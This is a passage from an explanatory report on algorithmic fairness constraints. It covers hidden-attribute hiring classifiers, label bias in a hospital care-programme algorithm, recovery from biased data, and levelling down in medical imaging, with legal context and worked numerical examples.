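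It also warned that an employer could easily assume that two people with a score of 70 had the same raw score or would do the job equally well, and that some applicants might claim minority status at the agency to get a better score. Opponents objected to the adjustment itself. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department, considered it intentional racial discrimination.

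The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The act also kept employers answerable for unequal selection rates, even though it outlawed the most direct way of making those rates equal.

New Haven, Connecticut, set aside the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

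Training with a hidden attribute seems to avoid New Haven's mistake, because the developer designs the whole test in advance with group rates in mind and nobody alters a result after seeing who passed. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) observe in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this fits the *Ricci* ruling well, but argue that it is a poor way to close a gap between groups.

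### A threshold that depends on resemblance

In the earlier lending example, group B makes up 20% of applicants. The penalty for violating demographic parity rewarded the classifier by 0.20 for selecting someone from group B and penalized it by 0.05 for selecting anyone else. When the classifier could see group membership, the threshold was 0.40 for group B and 0.525 for group A.

Now suppose that an employer trains a hiring classifier with the same subsidy and charge, but the classifier cannot see anyone's group. It can only estimate, from a person's other features, the chance q that they belong to group B. The average adjustment for people with those features is:

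δ = −0.20q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 − 0.25q

As before, the classifier selects someone if their chance of being qualified is above (1 + δ)/2, which is now 0.525 − 0.125q.

| Chance of belonging to group B, given the features | Adjustment δ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.175 | 0.41 |
| 50% | −0.075 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | +0.0375 | 0.52 |

The threshold falls below the original 0.50 only for people whose features look more like group B's than the average applicant's do. A member of group B whose features suggest a 5% chance of belonging to the group faces a threshold of about 0.52. If they have a 51% chance of being qualified, the employer now rejects them but would have hired them without the constraint. A member of group A with features typical of group B is hired with a 42% chance of being qualified.

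This effect depends on how well the other features predict group membership. If they identify everyone's group exactly, q is always 0 or 1, and the thresholds are the same as when the classifier sees the attribute. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be as legally suspect as one that uses the attribute openly. If the features contain no information about group membership, a classifier that uses only those features already selects both groups at the same rate and needs no constraint. Most real data lie between these extremes, where the constraint favours some members of a group over others for reasons unrelated to the job.

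The constraint also gives developers an incentive to collect a feature that predicts group membership but not ability, because adding it makes the gap easier to close. Without the constraint, they would have no reason to collect it.

### Hair length in place of experience

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 invented job candidates. The women have 5 years of work experience on average and the men 11. Past hiring depended only on experience, and a candidate with a little over 10 years had an even chance of being hired. The data also include hair length. Women have longer hair on average, but hair length did not affect past hiring.

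A classifier trained on 70% of the candidates using the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues, with sex hidden at decision time, was tested on the rest. It nearly equalised hiring rates, with the women's rate 5% above the men's, by letting long hair make up for missing experience. Several men with too little experience got jobs because their hair was long. Several women with more than 12 years of experience, who would almost certainly have been hired under the old practice, were rejected because their hair was short.

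Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible employer would record hair length, so they repeated the test on real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. The data cover about 9,000 students over 11 years and include their test scores, countries and interests, and whether the faculty judged each one good enough. The faculty had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected.

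The other features revealed little about sex. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could tell which was the woman 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The constraint still used this information, and it helped many men whose files resembled women's. It also changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including 5 women, all with files that resembled men's. Five is a small number in a test group of more than 4,000, but the constraint was supposed to help women.

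The constraint also fell short of its target. Without it, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The hidden-attribute method could raise that ratio to at most 77.6%, which would still fail the four-fifths rule. At the same accuracy, a separate threshold for each sex did only slightly better, at 78.3%, but separate thresholds could raise the ratio to almost 100% with an accuracy loss of less than 1%.

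They found larger differences on some public data sets. The table gives the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, with the last two columns at equal accuracy.

| Prediction task and groups | No constraint | Attribute hidden | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing, by marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
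| Employees leaving, by marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The poor results are partly due to the particular method, which limits a smooth approximation of the selection rates and made the real ratio slightly worse on the income and credit data. A better algorithm might do better with the attribute hidden, but it could not beat group thresholds. Once the two selection rates are fixed, the most accurate choice is to take the people most likely to be qualified from each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier without the attribute can at best match the accuracy of this approach.

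### The case for open group thresholds

The paper gives three reasons besides accuracy for using the attribute openly. With a threshold for each group, the constraint never causes a better-qualified woman to lose out to a less-qualified one. The developer can also require that no one in the disadvantaged group lose a place they would have had without the constraint. Finally, a policymaker can debate whether the difference between two thresholds is acceptable, whereas the strength of a penalty used in training is much harder to interpret.

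Group thresholds also leave the underlying estimates unchanged. A score trained only for accuracy estimates a definite quantity, even if that quantity comes from a biased record. Training under a constraint mixes this estimate with an adjustment for how closely an applicant resembles a group, so the score's meaning is no longer clear.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the criticism of hidden-attribute methods to the incentives that a classifier creates once an organisation uses it. The paper argues that these methods risk amplifying the injustice they are supposed to reduce. In the hair-length example, both men and women would have a reason to conform to a stereotype of women, and women who did not conform would be disadvantaged.

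Open thresholds are legally difficult in US hiring because the 1991 act bans different cutoffs for different groups on employment tests. Lipton and colleagues set legal questions aside when listing the advantages of open thresholds, so their argument is better read as a criticism of the rule than as advice to a US employer. They also accept that group thresholds can be discriminatory. Their example is Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education and also face discrimination there, so equal rates would be a doubtful goal.

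The proof assumes that the developer knows everyone's true chance of being qualified, which is hard to estimate for a group with little data. It covers limits on selection rates but not criteria such as equal opportunity. The advantage of transparency also depends on publishing the thresholds. The employment agencies of the 1980s used group membership but gave employers only the adjusted percentiles, so the National Academies committee worried that employers would misread them.

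### When both groups gain or both lose

The examples so far concern individuals who lose out while their group gains. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, study the effects on whole groups. They compare the most accurate possible classifiers with and without a fairness constraint, so their results do not depend on the training method. They cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, for decisions where being selected is a benefit.

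If the classifier can use the attribute, the group with the lower rate always gets a lower threshold and the other group a higher one. The lower rate therefore rises or stays the same, and the higher rate falls or stays the same. A stricter tolerance strengthens both effects.

The people added from the disadvantaged group are less likely to be qualified than those the classifier had already selected, so the qualified share of that group's selected members falls, while the other group's share rises. Yang and colleagues warn that this can make the disadvantaged group look riskier to anyone who judges it by results.

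When the attribute is hidden, both groups' rates can rise or both can fall. For example, a hypothetical employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and their files fall into four types. Applicants with the same type of file are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. The employer selects anyone with a better than even chance of being qualified.

| Type of file | Group A | Group B | Chance of being qualified, poor year | Chance of being qualified, good year |
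|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| Typical of group A | 30 | 10 | 55% | 80% |
| Typical of group B | 10 | 30 | 20% | 45% |
| Weak | 30 | 30 | 10% | 10% |

In both years, the employer selects the strong files and those typical of group A, which gives selection rates of 60% for group A and 40% for group B. To reach parity without seeing group membership, it can either drop the files typical of group A or add those typical of group B. In the poor year, dropping causes 4 extra mistakes and adding causes 24, so the classifier drops the files typical of group A. In the good year, these numbers are reversed, so it adds the files typical of group B instead.

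| Policy | Group A's rate | Group B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, either year | 60% | 40% |
| Parity with the attribute hidden, poor year | 30% | 30% |
| Parity with the attribute hidden, good year | 70% | 70% |
| Parity with the attribute available, poor year | 40% | 40% |
| Parity with the attribute available, good year | 60% | 60% |

Yang and colleagues attribute these shifts to "masked" candidates, people whose files look typical of the other group. In the poor year, the classifier cannot drop the 30 members of group A without also dropping the 10 members of group B whose files look like theirs. In the good year, 10 members of group A get jobs because their files look like group B's.

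If the model had used group membership, the employer could have reached parity with only 2 extra mistakes in either year. In the poor year, it would drop 20 members of group A and leave group B's rate at 40%, which is still levelling down. Using the attribute guarantees only that the lower rate will not fall, not that it will rise.

Yang and colleagues need strict conditions to prove that both rates fall. Dropping any selected person who resembles the advantaged group must narrow the gap with less loss of accuracy than adding anyone who resembles the disadvantaged group. This means that the original classifier selected nobody who resembled the disadvantaged group. Real applicant pools rarely meet these conditions. In most of them, a constraint will drop some people and add others, and the net effect on each group depends on the data.

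When group membership is hidden from the model, a group's rate may be below its original level at a loose tolerance and above it at a strict one. A developer who tries one tolerance therefore cannot assume that a stricter one will move the rate further in the same direction.

These results describe ideal classifiers based on everyone's true chances. A real classifier that uses the attribute could still lower the disadvantaged group's rate through estimation errors, particularly if the group is small.

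### Which group counts as disadvantaged

The guarantee for attribute-aware classifiers uses a different definition of disadvantage from the lending model of Liu and colleagues, which is why the two results seem to conflict. In that model, equal opportunity reduced loans to the group with lower credit scores, even though the bank set a threshold for each group. Liu and colleagues define the disadvantaged group as the one with lower average scores, whereas Yang and colleagues define it as the one that has the lower value of whichever rate the constraint equalises, before the constraint applies.

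In that lending example, the lower-scoring group had the lower approval rate but the higher true positive rate. By Yang and colleagues' definition, the group therefore counts as advantaged under equal opportunity, and their theorem correctly predicts that its true positive rate will not rise. Under demographic parity, the same group would count as disadvantaged, and its approval rate could not fall.

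The theorem also doesn't show whether a change in rates benefits people. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, demographic parity raised the lower-scoring group's approvals, as the theorem requires, but lowered its average credit score. An employer that wants to help a particular group should therefore check which group has the lower rate under the chosen fairness definition, and whether the additional people selected would benefit. If it hides the attribute from the classifier, it should repeat the first check, because Yang and colleagues note that a different group may then have the lower rate.

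### General language models as screeners

An employer may also ask a general-purpose language model to read and rank applications. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, explains in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how the existing rules for assessing adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. An employer can calculate selection rates for a language model's choices as easily as for a written test.

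Constraining those rates is harder, because the employer usually has not trained the model and so cannot add a penalty to its training. Deleting names from the applications does not reliably hide anyone's group, since schools, clubs, career breaks and wording can all reveal it. The employer could train a small classifier on the model's scores, with a parity constraint and group membership hidden, but that classifier would again set thresholds by resemblance. The employer could instead adjust the scores separately for each group, but Congress banned this kind of adjustment for employment tests in 1991.

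## A hospital care programme: constraints measured against biased labels

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial models to decide which patients to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these models. It did not take race as an input, but it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The developer had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how much care the patient would need.

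### A score calibrated for cost and not for health

The model uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict the patient's total cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and health records. The scores were calibrated for cost but not for health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same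 score, so the difference does not come only from how doctors record diagnoses.

The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understates Black patients' need. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers to care, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

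Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice. The programme exists partly to save money, and an industry evaluation also judged ten leading models by how well they predicted cost.

### What changed with the label

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share rose to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure measures the size of the disparity. It doesn't estimate what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year ahead, which is unavailable when a model makes its predictions.

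To see what a developer could achieve, the researchers trained three models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and excluded race, and only the label differed. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, among patients outside its training data.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
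|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Moving from the first label to the last nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model identified patients with more illness but less spending, which is a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to cut costs.

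Doctors' judgement corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process and added no fairness constraint.

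A count of chronic conditions may still understate the needs of patients with poor access to care, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file. It also measures how sick patients are, while the hospital ideally wants to know how much the programme would help them.

### Constraints that would have missed the problem

A developer who required calibration for cost would have found that the model already met that requirement. Equalised odds can also miss label bias, as in the earlier example of a lender whose files were wrong. In a hospital version of that example, two groups each have 100 patients, and 50 in each group need extra care. The hospital's records use high spending as the label for need, so they miss 20 of the 50 in group B, whose spending was too low. A classifier learns to reproduce the records exactly.

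| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need care | 50 | 50 |
| Patients who need care according to the records | 50 | 30 |
| Patients the classifier selects | 50 | 30 |
| True positive rate according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| Actual true positive rate | 100% | 60% |

The classifier satisfies equalised odds with a tolerance of zero, but it rejects 40% of the people in group B who need care. A stricter tolerance cannot help, because the gap in error rates between the groups, measured against the recorded labels, is already zero.

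Demographic parity ignores the records of need, so it would reveal the gap here, 50% against 30%. In the real programme, enforcing it would have worsened the bias against Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the data and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients qualified automatically. Equalising these rates at the same capacity would have taken away about a third of the Black patients' places, even though Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and the biased label already gave them too few places.

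### When equal opportunity repairs wrong labels

A fairness constraint can sometimes undo label bias and make the classifier more accurate. Blum and Stangl prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) for the case where the labels wrongly mark randomly selected qualified members of one group as unqualified.

Suppose patients who need care have one kind of file and everyone else has another. The records now miss 30 of the 50 people in need in group B, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 20. An unconstrained learner given group membership selects the right 50 people in group A but rejects everyone in group B, because rejecting them all produces 20 errors against the recorded labels, while selecting the 50 in need produces 30.

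Equal opportunity rules this out, since the recorded true positive rates would be 100% and 0%. A classifier can satisfy the constraint by selecting the people in need in both groups, with 30 apparent errors, or by rejecting everyone, with 70. Training produces the first classifier because it has fewer apparent errors. Its decisions are also correct, because the constraint has used group A's reliable records to correct the decisions about group B.

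Blum and Stangl's general model has two kinds of bias, both affecting only group B. Qualified people stay in the training data with probability β₊ and unqualified people with probability β₋. The records then list each remaining qualified person as unqualified with probability ν. Group B's share of the population is r, and even the best possible classifier is wrong about a share η of each group. With unlimited data, training under equal opportunity recovers this best classifier if both of these inequalities hold:

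(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

In each inequality, the first term is the effect of group A's correct records and the second is the effect of group B's. If the first inequality fails, the learner does better on the biased records by rejecting everyone, and if the second fails, by selecting everyone. When group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is.

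A noisier version of the example shows how recovery can fail. Each group has 50 promising files, but only 35 of those people need care, so η is 30%. The records miss 60% of the people in need in group B, listing only 14 of the 35. Selecting the promising files in both groups produces 51 apparent errors among them (15 in group A and 36 in group B), while rejecting them produces 49. The learner therefore rejects everyone, which satisfies equal opportunity because it selects 0% of the people in need in each group. If group A were three times as large, selecting the promising files would produce 81 apparent errors and rejecting them 119, so the learner would correctly select them.

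The theorem also assumes that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both, which implies that the groups have equal base rates. In the care programme, the groups had different rates of illness. The assumption of random errors is also doubtful there, because the model's inputs included past spending, which helps to predict which patients' needs the cost label will miss. If a classifier can distinguish the patients whom the records miss from those they include, it can reject the missed patients and still satisfy equal opportunity, as in the table above.

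Equalised odds cannot correct wrong labels even under Blum and Stangl's assumptions. In the example where the records miss 30 people, the right classifier selects all 30, but they count as false positives in the records. Its recorded false positive rate is then 30 out of 80 (37.5%) in group B and zero in group A, which violates equalised odds.

Blum and Stangl also class demographic parity as inadequate. In their counterexample, half of group B's qualified members are missing from the data, so a perfect classifier selects a third of the group's remaining members but half of group A, which violates parity. Their conclusion seems too strong where only the labels are wrong. Changing someone's label doesn't change whether a given classifier selects them, so the right classifier in the example, which selects 50% of each group, still satisfies parity.

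Reweighting the data until both groups have the same share of recorded positives works when the data have only missing people or only wrong labels, but Blum and Stangl show that it can fail when both occur. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 200 members. Two thirds of its 150 unqualified members are missing from the data, and the records list half of its 50 qualified members as unqualified. The data then contain 100 people from group B, 25 of them listed as qualified. Group A has the same share, so reweighting changes nothing.

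### Whether the constraint still holds on the true labels

A developer may accept a classifier that is not the best possible and ask only whether a constraint that holds on biased data also holds in reality. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) answered this question for three kinds of error.

| Error in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
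|---|---|---|---|
| Records list qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Records list unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified | Holds | Generally fails | Holds |
| Scores for the disadvantaged group are wrong | Generally fails | Generally fails | Generally fails |

Equalised odds needs both of the last two columns, so each of these errors affects it. The first row assumes that the records miss the same fraction of qualified people at every score. The true positive rate then stays correct, because the number of qualified people above the threshold and the total number of qualified people shrink in proportion. The false positive rate is wrong because the records count the missed people as unqualified, and they have higher scores than the rest of that group. The third row has two exceptions. Equal opportunity is unaffected if the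 scores are wrong only for unqualified people, and equal false positive rates are unaffected if the scores are wrong only for qualified people.

A constraint can make two groups' rates equal while leaving both low. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that the first kind of error raises the thresholds for both groups under all three constraints. They also simulated lending with real credit scores, understating Black applicants' chances of repayment. Even at fairly low levels of error, a lender with no constraint stopped lending to Black applicants. Every constraint they tried prevented this, but did not remove all the damage from the biased records.

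They also tested the reductions method on income and German credit data after adding label errors. When they relabelled low-earning men as high earners, the real gap in true positive rates under equal opportunity grew by about 5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the error rate. The gap in selection rates under demographic parity barely changed. On the credit data, the same kind of error hardly affected equal opportunity, partly because few people in the advantaged group were unqualified. In some tests, the constrained classifiers were more accurate on the original labels than the unconstrained one.

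Liao and Naghizadeh had to treat the original labels as the truth, and they acknowledge that those labels probably contain biases of their own.

### Residual unfairness

Even when every label is correct, an earlier biased process may have decided who has a label. For example, a bank only knows whether someone repays a loan if it lent to them. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study classifiers that satisfy a fairness constraint on such data but violate it in the whole population. They call the remaining gap residual unfairness.

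For example, two groups each have 100 people who would repay a loan, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the past, a bank lent to members of group A who scored above 20 but required members of group B to score above 60. It now trains a classifier under an equal opportunity constraint, using its records of past borrowers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 100 | 100 |
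| Of these, people in the bank's records | 80 | 40 |
| New threshold | 40 | 70 |
| True positive rate in the records | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |
| True positive rate among everyone | 60% | 30% |

The old policy removed group B's lower scorers from the data, so the group's true positive rate looks higher than it is. A single threshold of 70 would actually give both groups a rate of 30%, but the records would show 37.5% for group A and 75% for group B. A developer would then conclude that group A needed help.

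Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the residual unfairness falls on the same group that the earlier process disadvantaged. Whether someone is missing from the bank's data depends on their score. People are also missing from the data in Blum and Stangl's model, but there qualified people are removed at random, so the true positive rate among those who remain is still correct.

A developer that has data on the characteristics of the whole population, even without outcomes, can give more weight to the kinds of people the records under-represent. Kallus and Zhou used this approach to study police stops in New York, where the records cover only people whom officers chose to stop. Reweighting cannot account for group B's repayers with scores below 60, because the bank has no past borrowers like them.

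### Measures that take the records as true

A classifier that copies the hospital's records satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, so Wachter and colleagues call equalised odds bias preserving and demographic parity bias transforming. They argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. An organisation that uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions about people may therefore have to justify that choice. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for achieving substantive equality.

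One objection is that the definition concerns perfect classifiers, and real ones are imperfect. Equal opportunity is bias preserving by this definition, but training under it corrects the bias in Blum and Stangl's model, because no classifier can copy random errors. A measure's category therefore doesn't determine the effect of training under it.

The category also depends on which records the developer uses. Equal opportunity calculated on cost would preserve the effects of unequal access to care. If it were calculated on an accurate measure of health instead, the programme would have to reach the same share of sick patients in each group, which is close to what a critic of the cost label wants.

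The calculation for demographic parity in the care programme shows that bias-transforming measures can also do harm when the groups' needs really differ. Wachter and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns inequality that someone has reason to think unjust, and that greater illness among Black patients is a reason to give them more places. But a developer must then have evidence about patients' needs, which demographic parity does not provide.

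### Working with an imperfect label

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a hospital whose only label is cost can sometimes do better by giving the model less information. They trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health.

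At every programme size tested, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions in the following year than the larger model did. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending well, but among equally sick patients it partly reflects access to care, so the larger model learned more of the label's bias.

Under a linearity condition, leaving out an input provably improves predictions of the true outcome if, among otherwise similar people, the input rises with the recorded label and falls with the true outcome. The same reasoning can favour leaving neighbourhood out of a model trained on re-arrests. Developers rarely observe the true outcome, so they have to judge from other knowledge how the input relates to it.

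Another option is to collect several possible labels for a small sample before training the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests this on the care-programme problem, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. It compares three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) by measuring how well a model can learn each one for each group, and reports that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could realistically check that many records, but the method can only choose among the labels collected.

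### Regulation since the study

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the day the study came out. According to Government Technology, they identified the product as Impact Pro and told the company to show that it was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

A 2024 federal rule requires the health organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The care model would fall under this duty because it used age and sex, although its bias came from its cost label. A tool trained on the same label without any of the listed inputs would not be covered by the duty, but the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

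Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that the federal health department (HHS) had reorganised and removed some of its guidance, which left its enforcement plans unclear. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced that a court had struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) list of those parts does not include the provision on decision tools.

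Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect unequal treatment. His proposals are for hospital leaders, who decide which tools to buy and can use contracts to demand information from vendors. A buyer of a model like the one in the 2019 study would need to know which outcome the vendor trained it to predict, and to compare its scores with patients' health as well as their costs.

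## Medical diagnosis: equality reached by making results worse

In the care programme, a constraint could miss the bias because the labels were wrong. A constraint can also do harm when every diagnosis in the data is correct. Suppose a classifier detects a disease in 90% of sick patients in group A and 80% in group B. After its developer retrains it under equal opportunity, it detects the disease in 78% of sick patients in both groups. This closes the gap, but more sick patients in each group now go undiagnosed.

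Achieving equality by making results worse is called levelling down. It is harder to defend in diagnosis than in lending. A bank that turns down one applicant can lend the money to another, but missing a tumour in a patient from group A doesn't help anyone in group B.

### Why the constraint allows it

Suppose each group has 100 sick patients.

| | Detected in group A | Detected in group B | Gap | Missed in total |
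|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 30 |
| Both rates lowered | 78 | 78 | 0 | 44 |
| Group B's rate raised | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |

Equal opportunity limits | TPR(A) − TPR(B) |, where TPR is the true positive rate. Raising or lowering both rates by the same amount does not change this difference, so the last two classifiers satisfy the constraint equally well. Only the objective, usually the overall number of errors, can rank one above the other.

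A learner that minimises total errors often closes the gap in detection rates between groups the wrong way. Suppose that lowering group B's threshold enough to close the gap finds 10 more sick patients but causes 30 more false alarms, a net increase of 20 errors. Raising group A's threshold instead misses 10 more sick patients but avoids 6 false alarms, a net increase of 4. A learner that counts all errors equally would therefore raise group A's threshold. If a missed disease counted as much as five false alarms, lowering group B's threshold would be worthwhile even without a fairness constraint.

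Moving thresholds in this way would leave both groups between 80% and 90%. Both can fall to 78% only if something else goes wrong. The classifier may not have access to group membership, as in the hiring case, or training may have made it worse at recognising the disease. A penalty on the gap between groups can make it worse, because scores that carry little information about disease differ little between groups. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, describe the extreme case of a classifier that labels everyone healthy. If fewer than 10% of patients are ill, it is over 90% accurate and satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, but it misses every sick patient.

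### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, tested whether methods for closing gaps have this effect on real images. They used two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and trained neural networks to recognise a collapsed lung, a fracture, or an X-ray with nothing wrong ("no finding"). They compared patients by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age, using three kinds of training:

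- **Simple baselines:** ordinary training, training on data rebalanced so that every group appears equally often, and a separate model for each group.
- **Methods aimed at equalised odds:** one uses an adversary, a second model that tries to guess a patient's group from the score. Two others penalise differences between the groups' scores among patients with the same diagnosis, and a fourth adjusts penalty weights much as the reductions method does.
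- **Methods aimed at the worst results:** these give more weight to the group, or to the individual images, on which the model does badly.

Ordinary training left significant performance gaps between groups, especially between age groups, and every model did much worse on older patients. For the worst-off group, no method did significantly better than rebalancing the data.

The researchers then raised the penalty step by step in three of the methods aimed at equalised odds. With a large enough penalty, the gaps in true and false positive rates closed. But no measure of performance improved for any group without a matching loss on another measure. At the penalties that achieved equalised odds, the models were much worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and their probabilities were badly calibrated. The models that ranked patients best in the worst-off group had small penalties,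 which left the gaps largely in place.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that diagnosis may be harder in older patients because they often have several illnesses at once. If so, a fairness penalty cannot add the information missing from their X-rays, so it can narrow the gap only by making the model use less of the information in younger patients' X-rays.

Some of the age gap may also come from inaccurate labels. A program produced the labels by applying rules to radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "no finding", only 64% described a normal X-ray. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, with no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. An accurate diagnosis of an older patient may therefore sometimes have counted as an error, and better labels might narrow the age gap without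 any fairness constraint.

### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

Levelling down isn't inevitable. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 study, reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and looked for those with the smallest gap at each level of overall performance. With ordinary training, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the other methods closed this gap and still ranked patients about as well.

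Zhang and colleagues tracked what happened as the penalty rose, while Yang and colleagues picked the best compromises from a large set of models. Choosing well among many models may avoid much of the damage that a strong penalty does. But even then, for "no finding", smaller gaps in error rates came with larger gaps in calibration between groups. Average precision, which reflects how many flagged patients really have the condition, also fell.

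Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on images from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well in Boston usually performed well elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive correlation.

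One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which a general hospital adopts a system that a children's hospital has found equally accurate for both sexes. The finding may not hold for adults, and a hospital adopting a system often lacks the expert labels needed to check.

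Developers who cannot test their models at other hospitals can choose the one whose internal features reveal the least about patients' demographics. Yang and colleagues found that, among models that performed well enough, this rule led to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. They also recommend that hospitals keep monitoring results for each group after they start using a model.

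*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) studies diagnosis from images that software has reconstructed. On chest X-rays, bias-reduction methods tended to narrow gaps in equal opportunity slightly, with little change in performance. Performance fell more on a set of brain tumour scans. The effect therefore seems to vary with the task, so a developer has to measure it for each group.

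### One risk threshold for diabetes screening

Equalising rates can also take tests from patients who need them and give tests to patients who don't. The diabetes data that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used to criticise equal error rates also show what other constraints do to patients. The data cover 18,000 Americans aged 18 to 70, and the model estimates risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. The researchers compare a single threshold of 1.5%, above which they assume a test is worthwhile, with three other policies:

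| Policy | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Remove race from the model | About 9% get a test that is not worthwhile | Nearly 14% miss a worthwhile test |
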